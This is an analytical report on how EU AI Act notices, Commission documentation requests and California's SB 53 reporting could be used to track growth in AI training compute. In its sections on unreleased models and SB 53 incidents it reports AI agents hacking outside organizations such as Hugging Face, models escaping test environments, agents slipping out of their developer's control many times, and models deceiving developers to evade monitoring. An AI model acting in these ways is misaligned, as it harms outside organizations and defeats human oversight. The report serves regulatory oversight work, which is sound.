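Notices about modified models could distort a dataset of training compute. Under the guidelines, a company should report the amount of compute that triggered the duty to notify, which for a modified model appears to be the compute used for the modification alone. An analyst who put these figures in the same column as full training totals would think that some companies had built models with much less compute than they had. The problem is small so far because few modifications were large enough to qualify when the Commission wrote the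 guidelines, but the Commission expected the number to grow.

### Contesting the classification

When a provider sends its notice, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which must supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design and training methods and to give the number of parameters and training examples. Those two numbers would often be enough to check the reported compute. Providers of the leading models have little chance of winning this argument, so the Commission may learn most about the notified models that are furthest from the frontier.

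Safeguards don't help a provider contest the classification, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that the model never posed it. The provider's other duties continue during the challenge. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to be seriously wrong.

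The standard for these decisions moves over time, because a model has high-impact capabilities only if it matches the most advanced models of the day. One factor the Commission considers is how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have had no case for removing it from the systemic-risk class in 2024 but a good one in 2027. If many providers of older or smaller models made that case successfully, the number of systemic-risk models could stay flat while the number above 10^25 FLOP kept rising. To measure that growth, the Commission would need to keep the notices of models that it later removed from the class.

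### Models that the Commission designates

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive, according to the Commission's FAQ. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

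The Commission can also designate a model when its provider failed to send a required notice. The provider's duties then date back to when the model first met the condition. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives companies a good reason to report a borderline model.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law. An undated Commission page describes the threshold as "currently under review". Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would match the American laws but exclude many models from future notices.

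### How many notices have arrived

No official count of notices is publicly known. The clearest statement is in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which explains what would change in August 2026. It gives notification as an example of the companies' duties and adds that the AI Office has "therefore received information" and held technical discussions with them since 2025. This suggests at least some notices have arrived, but the information could also have come from the discussions or from documents that companies submit under the EU's voluntary code of practice.

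The timing supports the same conclusion. Under the guidelines, companies that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, and meant to release it in the EU later, were expected to notify the Commission within two weeks. Several companies must have been in that position. But the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year, so some may have sent their notices late.

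The number of companies involved is probably small, since the European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of companies that make the systemic-risk and other foundation models covered by the new rules, but did not specify which of them had models above 10^25 FLOP.

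### The list required by Article 52(6)

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date. The Act sets no deadline for the first edition, and no official list is known to exist as of December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reported that in September 2026 the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

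The Commission could publish the names of models with systemic risk that anyone in Europe can already buy, and add each new model on its release. The Act protects trade secrets, and a list that included models still in training would reveal companies' plans, but that is a poor reason to leave out released models. The Commission could also publish how many notices it receives each quarter, which would reveal much less than the combined compute figures that BIS would have had to protect.

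Even a complete list would have limited value for forecasting, because Article 52(6) does not require it to state how much compute each model used. Outsiders would learn which models the Commission places in the class and, if it dated the entries, how quickly the class was growing. They could test their own estimates for models near the threshold against the list, but they would not learn whether a model had used 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

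### Comparison with independent counts

Without an official number, the best available comparison is between an independent count of models and the number of notices the rules should produce. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Developers announced roughly two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have passed 60 by the end of 2026, and it is probably higher because training compute has continued to grow.

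The European Commission has not necessarily received a notice for any of the models in the June 2025 count, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission applies this later deadline to such a model throughout its life, so a company could argue that the deadline also covers a 2026 update. Official figures might therefore jump in the summer of 2027 as companies report models that are several years old. Anyone who plots notices by the date they arrived could mistake this jump for a surge in development.

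At two a month, developers would have announced about 32 more models between August 2025 and December 2026. Even these models could lead to far fewer than 32 notices.

One reason is that the Commission and outsiders count models differently. Under the guidelines, a large pre-training run and everything the same company later does to the resulting model count as one model. A developer that released four improved versions in a year, all built on one pre-training run, might have to submit only one notice, while a public database could list four models. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to send a new notice if later training raised the total from 4 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. This gap would grow as developers used a larger share of their compute for later training.

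Some models are also not sold in the EU. If a developer clearly rules out any use of its model there, but another company builds it into a product for the European market, that company becomes the provider. If no company does this, the Commission is not entitled to a notice, however large the model is. A developer that releases its model in Europe months after its American release should notify the Commission once it plans the European release, but this may be later than an independent count would include the model.

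Unreleased models are harder to classify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that never intends to sell its strongest model may therefore not have to notify. But the guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is debatable whether this covers a model that writes most of the code for a company's products. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organizations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

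Planned models, by contrast, raise the Commission's count relative to public counts. The Commission should know about training runs that are under way or about to start, including some that companies will later cancel, and none of these appear in a public count.

The Commission's count could be far below an independent count even if every company obeyed the law. Of the 32 models announced since August 2025, suppose that four are not available in the EU and 12 are new versions of models already counted. That leaves 16. If companies have also reported three models still in training, the Commission would have 19 notices, compared with an independent total of more than 60. A low official count would therefore be weak evidence that companies were breaking the rules.

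Matching individual models would be a better check than comparing totals. If outsiders estimated that a model released in Europe in 2026 used 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and the Commission had received no notice for its pre-training run, the permitted error would be too small to account for the missing notice. The Commission would have good grounds to ask the company for an explanation.

The Commission may need such leads because companies report their own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' statements about compute. The Commission can now demand the records behind a notice, but if a company has sent no notice, the Commission first has to know that the model exists.

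## Other data the EU can demand, and its first requests in August 2026

A company's notice about a systemic-risk model has to contain little more than a compute figure. The AI Act also requires developers to keep much more detailed technical records, and for many more models. *Annex XI* to the Act lists what these records must contain for any general-purpose model. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. That is a hundredth of the threshold for notices, so truncation would distort the data much less if officials collected these records.

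### The technical records

Annex XI requires providers to document the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computation and time used for training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of systemic-risk models must also include their evaluation results and describe any red-teaming. The annex does not specify how precise the information must be, and providers must include each item only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

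The *Model Documentation Form* is more exact. It belongs to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, present the form as an easy way for signatories to compile the required information. These entries matter most for measuring growth:

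| Quantity | Detail for the AI Office | Detail for national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total, to two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being over 1 trillion |
| Training data | Number of tokens or other units, to two significant figures | The same, to one significant figure |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip, to one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months |
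| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Compute to run the finished model on a sample task | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same |

The public sees none of this unless a company chooses to publish it. Companies that build products on the model receive the parameter range and the types of training data, but no compute or energy figures. The AI Office has to request the entries meant for it, and national authorities have to ask through the AI Office. The office must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for what it strictly needs for a task under the Act.

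The Commission probably couldn't request data just to measure the industry's growth. But it is reviewing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and it can hardly do that well without knowing how much compute recent models used. That is a reasonable basis for asking every provider for at least the form's line on compute.

With the whole form, officials could check the figures against each other. The form's sample entries include 400,000 days of use for A100 chips, 200,000 for H100 chips, and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company entered all three for one model. At their peak 16-bit speeds, those chips could have done about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would be reporting 86% utilization, when 30–50% is typical. Officials would have reason to ask whether it had made a mistake or had trained partly with 8-bit numbers. If the run took 90 days, another of the sample entries, they could also work out that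 the company used about 6,700 chips on average, which it doesn't have to disclose in a notice.

The form gives only the total number of parameters, but some models use a fraction of them on each token. Officials could estimate the number in use from the last row of the table. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so if a company reports 2 × 10^16 FLOP for generating 100,000 tokens, its model uses roughly 100 billion parameters per token. They could then put that number into the six-times rule and compare the result with the reported training compute.

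Energy figures are probably more useful to electricity planners than to AI forecasters. Planners could calculate, for example, that a training run that used 100,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days drew 46 megawatts on average. Metered energy would also be a good independent check on reported compute. But if a company doesn't know its energy consumption, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from its computing resources, and such an estimate is only the compute figure converted to other units. Signatories have to explain their method, so officials could tell metered figures from estimates. A company may also enter "N/A" if its cloud or chip supplier hasn't provided the necessary information.

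Signatories must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model went on the market, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In 2030 the Commission could therefore use a single round of requests to get about five years of figures in one format, which is more consistency than BIS's 2024 proposal guaranteed.

The series would have some gaps. More than twenty companies have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta declined and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. Both still have to keep the records in Annex XI, but they don't have to use the form's units or match its precision.

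### Forecasts of the next risk tier

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Under its Measure 1.1, each signatory writes a framework for managing severe risks, in which it defines tiers of increasingly dangerous capability, for example in cyberattacks. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability, with its reasons. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in its template for these frameworks.

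Unlike most of the EU's data, these estimates concern what models will be able to do, and they come from the people who know most about unreleased work. The Code also lets signatories draw on "aggregate forecasts" made with other providers. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026, but no combined forecast is publicly known. The taskforce's July meeting covered monitoring models after release, managing systemic risk, and copyright, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

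A hypothetical example shows how a combined forecast might work. In January 2027 three companies agree on a definition of the next cyber tier, and each gives the probability that it will have a model above that tier by certain dates:

| | By June 2027 | By December 2027 | By June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Company B | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Company C | 5% | 20% | 50% |
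| Average | 12% | 37% | 67% |
| At least one company, if their progress is unrelated | 32% | 76% | 97% |

The average describes a typical company, but an official preparing for the first such model needs to know the chance that at least one company will have one. If the companies' progress were unrelated, the chance that all three would fall short by December 2027 would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, so the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. But they buy similar chips and learn from each other's methods, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If their progress were perfectly correlated, the chance would equal the highest individual probability, 50%. The actual chance is probably between 50% and 76%.

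Officials could later score the forecasts, for example with the Brier score, a common measure. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If only company A had passed the tier by December 2027, company A would score (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. Company B would score 0.16 and company C 0.04, for an average of 0.15. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. Officials would need several years of scores to learn much, because the three companies are in the same industry and their results are not independent. Date ranges without probabilities are harder to score, since a company could avoid being wrong by giving a very wide range.

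A more serious problem is that signatories define their own tiers. One company's next cyber tier may be another's current one, which would make an average of their forecast dates meaningless. Each company also has a large say in whether its own model has reached a tier. Because a higher tier calls for stronger safeguards, a company that had forecast 2028 might be slow to conclude that its model had reached the tier in 2027. Any combined forecast would also leave out Meta unless it volunteered a forecast of its own.

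### The first formal requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to make providers hand over technical documentation, training-data summaries and model reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information".

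Accounts differ on who received the requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that requests about systemic risk went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading developers, and to more than 30 other providers. It dates the Commission's confirmation to 29 August, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had already confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

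According to Euractiv, the Commission asked the more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's report is more reliable because it is based on an interview with the responsible official, and it fits Mätzler's account that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

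None of these accounts mentions parameters, training compute or energy. Three weeks after gaining the power to demand such figures, the Commission apparently used it to ask about security and copyright instead. The copyright requests do show that the AI Office knows of more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. According to Virkkunen, the requests went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions, so the full number must be higher if any provider had done both.

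The Commission has not published the replies or said how many companies answered. In October, Euronews reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. The two companies had first volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests Euronews reported may have been the August ones, since Virkkunen listed much the same subjects in October.

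In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The incident count would be the first number that any known request is sure to produce, though it would measure failures rather than growth.

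The AI Office has few people to analyse what it receives. The unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They could easily handle the numbers from 30 completed documentation forms, which would fit in a small spreadsheet. The written parts are also manageable, since the form's recommended lengths come to about 2,700 words per model for the AI Office. Verification would take far more work, because officials would have to go through a company's computing logs to confirm its chip-days, and the same unit also has to test models.

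### Public summaries of training data

Providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each model. The AI Office issued a six-page template in July 2025, covering the model, its data sources and how the provider processed the data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five completed summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared.

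The situation had not improved much by late August. Euractiv reported that many developers had supplied only cursory information or none. Some could still cite the August 2027 deadline for older models, but that deadline does not apply to new ones.

If companies neglected a public document, they may have been just as slow with confidential records, which outsiders cannot check. Training data is a special case, though, because a detailed list of sources could help copyright holders sue.

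Even complete summaries would reveal little about scale. They are meant to help people enforce their rights, and the Act's recitals call for them to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. They are therefore unlikely to give outsiders a precise token count for the six-times rule. They could show a change in the mix of data, for instance if more developers began to report artificial data or their own users' conversations.

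### Models that never reach the market

In July 2026, a security incident made the scope of the Act's exclusion for research models and prototypes a practical question. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, had carried out the break-in, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

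According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The AI Office probably did not learn of it that way. OpenAI did report the incident to the office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An anonymously reposted article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew.

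Benifei also wanted the office to use its powers more actively, and later events support that view. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a formal report. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations.

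Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face attack. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that it probably did not, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies when a model breaks out of a test its developer meant to contain.

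The Commission has a reasonable case that the Act covers this attack because one of the two models was OpenAI's flagship product. Its case would be weaker if only an internal model had been involved. OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach in mid-October.

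The same exclusion could distort a measurement of growth, because signatories need the documentation form ready only when they put a model on the market. Suppose that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and that over one year the delay between finishing the best models and releasing them rises from three months to nine. Models released at the start and end of that year would have finished training only six months apart, so their forms would show compute growing 2.2-fold (the square root of five) instead of fivefold. Notices would correct some of this error, since a company must submit one once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, which may be well before release. But notices cover only models that companies intend to sell in the EU.

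## California's SB 53: public transparency reports and confidential summaries

The EU publishes almost none of the information it collects about training compute. California makes more of its reporting public by requiring developers to publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, also requires them to send two kinds of confidential report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). None of these reports has to state how much compute a model used.

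The law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. In a September 2025 analysis, California Assembly staff described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

The law's findings are more ambitious than its requirements. In them, the legislature describes a need to "track the frontier" of AI research, complains that some developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 made the reports mandatory but standardized very little of their content.

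### Who has to report

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention generating artificial training data, or training a parent model for a smaller one to imitate, so two companies could reach different totals for similar work.

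The developer must have used that much compute itself, so a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not have to report anything.

A *large* frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers have to publish the results of risk assessments or report on internal use, and only they can be fined under the law, by up to $1 million per violation. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, fail to publish anything and face no fine under this part of the law.

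### The fields in each report

Every frontier developer's public transparency report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the types of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large developers must also include in their transparency reports summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. A developer must publish the report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report can be part of a longer document, such as the system card many developers publish to describe a model and its tests.

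The first kind of confidential report summarizes "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from a large developer's use of its own models. Developers send these summaries to Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and explain in writing. The law doesn't specify what fields the summaries must include.

The second kind covers critical safety incidents, which any frontier developer must report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. The form has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

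The law also doesn't require any of these reports to include energy use or the number of parameters, training tokens or chips. The release date is the only required item in the public report that is given in fixed units.

### What the 10^26 threshold reveals

If a developer publishes a report because SB 53 requires one, readers can infer that the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but not how much more. The required fields could be the same for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and one trained with 5 × 10^27, about 45 times as much.

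Even the lower bound depends on knowing why the company published its system card. Developers published system cards before the law existed, and they can still do so for models below the threshold. The law doesn't require them to state that a model is above the threshold, so a system card alone doesn't prove that it is.

Growth is even harder to infer. Suppose a company releases a model in February that it describes as below the threshold, then reports a successor as a frontier model in November. The first used at most 10^26 FLOP and the second used more, so compute increased, but the increase could be 5% or fiftyfold. If both models were above the threshold, readers wouldn't even know which had used more.

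A second threshold would help. Suppose the February model was on sale in Europe and its developer correctly concluded it was below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its successor would then have used more than ten times as much compute, which over nine months equals growth of more than 21-fold a year. Such cases will be rare, because a developer would have to pass both thresholds between one model and the next. The EU also hasn't published the list that would make them easier to find.

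The threshold is more useful for finding out when companies reach a given scale. For example, if one developer first passed 10^26 FLOP in January 2026 and another in July 2027, the second was 18 months behind at that level. If both were growing fivefold a year, the second would be training with about one-eleventh of the leader's compute. Crossings before 2026 could not be recorded under the law, so this method works better for followers than for leaders.

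For the leading developers, the lower bound will become less informative every year. The largest known training run in July 2026 was at five times the threshold. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would be at 25 times the threshold by mid-2027 and 125 times by mid-2028, but the required report would still show only that it had passed 10^26 operations.

SB 53 lets developers redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But compute isn't a required field, so a company can leave it out without making a redaction and doesn't have to explain the omission.

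### Turning public reports into a dataset

An analyst comparing releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would want at least five columns in a spreadsheet. The law supports some of them much better than others:

| Column | What SB 53 guarantees | Comparable between companies? | Comparable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | The date | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | Nothing beyond the lower bound | No | No |
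| Evaluation scores | A summary of risk-assessment results, which need not contain scores | Only on the same test with the same settings | Until the test or settings change |
| Risk-threshold findings | A summary of results under the company's own framework | Rarely, because companies set their own thresholds | Within one company, until it changes its framework |
| Outside testers | The extent of their involvement | Roughly | Roughly |

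Release dates form the cleanest data series, but the number of releases is a poor measure of progress. Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a modified model is different enough to need a new report. One company might put a year's improvements into a single release, while another might split the same improvements into four releases and publish four times as many reports.

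Evaluation scores carry more information, and many system cards contain far more of them than the law requires. Here is an invented example in which two companies report the share of tasks their models completed on a test of cyberattack skills:

| Release | Version of the test | Attempts allowed per task | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, March | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Company A, September | 2 | 1 | 45% |
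| Company B, September | 2 | 10 | 89% |

A reader could be wrong to conclude from these figures that company A barely improved in six months, or that company B's model is almost twice as good as company A's.

Version 2 of the test might be much harder. If company A's March model would have scored only 25% on it, the real improvement was 20 points. Running at least one old model on the new test would show this. Without a model scored on both versions, the March and September results belong to separate series.

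Company B's score depends on allowing ten attempts per task. If its model has a 20% chance of completing each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. On a single attempt it would score 20%, less than half of company A's 45%. The ten-attempt figure is valid, since a real attacker can try repeatedly, but it can't be compared directly with the other scores.

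Other settings can change a score in the same way, including which software tools the model can use, how long it may work, and whether its safeguards are on. A usable record would include all of these with the score. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report any of them, so a company could comply by writing that it had assessed cyber risk and found it acceptable.

Companies also move to harder tests as scores near 100%, so a long series has to be built from several shorter ones, linked in the same way. An outside tester, such as Scale AI with its DualChem questions, can run one test on many companies' models more easily than a developer can.

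Risk-threshold findings can provide useful milestones in a company's progress, such as the date of its first model to reach the "high" tier for biological weapons. But companies define their own tiers, as they do under the EU's code, and SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, which may not make clear that a model has reached a new tier.

The law helps analysts notice when a company changes its thresholds. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. If a company raised the threshold for its "high" tier in June, an analyst could mark a break in the series that month and avoid mistaking the effect of the new definition for slower progress.

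For outside testers, "the extent" of involvement could mean their names, the number of days they had, or just a sentence saying that they took part. An analyst could at least record whether outside testers took part. This would show whether outside testing was becoming more common, but it would count a week with full access the same as an afternoon with the public version.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check the entries in a transparency report before publication. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading the public about how they follow their frameworks. A company that volunteered a wrong compute figure would arguably break neither rule. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are also exempt.

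### Models that companies use only internally

A company "deploys" a model under SB 53 when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A developer could therefore have its strongest model do internal research for a year without having to publish a report on it.

The confidential summaries are meant to cover this gap. They would be quarterly, like the reports BIS proposed in 2024, and could contain the earliest official evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. But without fixed fields, one company might describe how much of its code a model writes, while another discusses only the security of its weights. The requirement to summarize "any assessment" also leaves unclear what a company must submit for a quarter in which it made no assessment.

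These summaries are also the hardest of California's reports for anyone else to see. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES and the attorney general share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The annual public report won't include them either, since it covers only incidents.

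It isn't known how many summaries Cal OES has received. Its undated web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal for the summaries and incident reports but gives no figures for either.

### The incidents that count

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury;
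2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

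The state said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third categories. The fourth is the closest fit, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and it's debatable whether the exclusion would cover a cybersecurity test that went wrong. Even if it didn't, the state would still have had to find that the models used deception against OpenAI and that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

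As a result, an attack that made international news does not have to appear in California's incident data. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original one. OpenAI also asked for a stronger law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in late August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quoted the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards".

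California got its most striking incident figure by another route, a state investigation of OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened the investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, as Duball reported at the start of October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

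That figure deserves some weight because the complaint attributes it to the company. But the complaint's introduction doesn't say what period the 80 incidents cover or define losing control, so readers can't calculate a rate. One incident might be an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have, and another might be the Hugging Face attack, which the complaint says lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. A second count next year would be useful only if OpenAI applied the same definition.

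### Compliance in the first year

SB 53 doesn't require the state to keep a register of frontier developers or collect their public reports. Anyone who wants to know how many companies have complied has to search the companies' websites and work out which models needed a report, which is hard because the reports don't have to disclose training compute. As under BIS's proposal, a company that has published nothing may be below the threshold or breaking the law.

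California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the best-known enforcement action of the year, relies on laws older than SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the same two grounds. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum penalty. He may have chosen the older laws because they don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

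Some of the allegations still overlap with SB 53. California's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, and SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't comply with its published framework. If a court made OpenAI hand over its records, the state could learn more about the company than SB 53's confidential reports are likely to show.

But subpoenas don't guarantee good data. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. In a statement that Smalley quotes, it said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, had notified the affected organizations, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

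The main outside study of the law so far is more a guide to implementing it than an audit of compliance. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (November 2026) see SB 53 as a critical first step, but want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat basic questions, such as which companies the rules should cover and how detailed safety frameworks should be, as still open in California. Some of the contributors have since joined Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't discredit their advice, but an audit should come from people more independent of the companies and the regulator.

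California has started to add outside checks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. One creates a system for certifying independent organizations to assess AI models for safety risks, and the other sets standards for AI auditors. Certified organizations could in principle check how a developer calculated its compute, although their stated purpose is to assess safety.

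On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed further measures, under which the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, expand incident reporting and be able to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations, and most would presumably need new legislation.

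Of the main proposals, the most promising for forecasters is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce a cap, officials would need some measure of how much AI research the models were doing themselves. If companies had to report that measure regularly and by one definition, forecasters would learn something they can't learn from compute figures. The main proposals don't include a published compute figure.

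### The annual reports due from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports from employees who work on these risks. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

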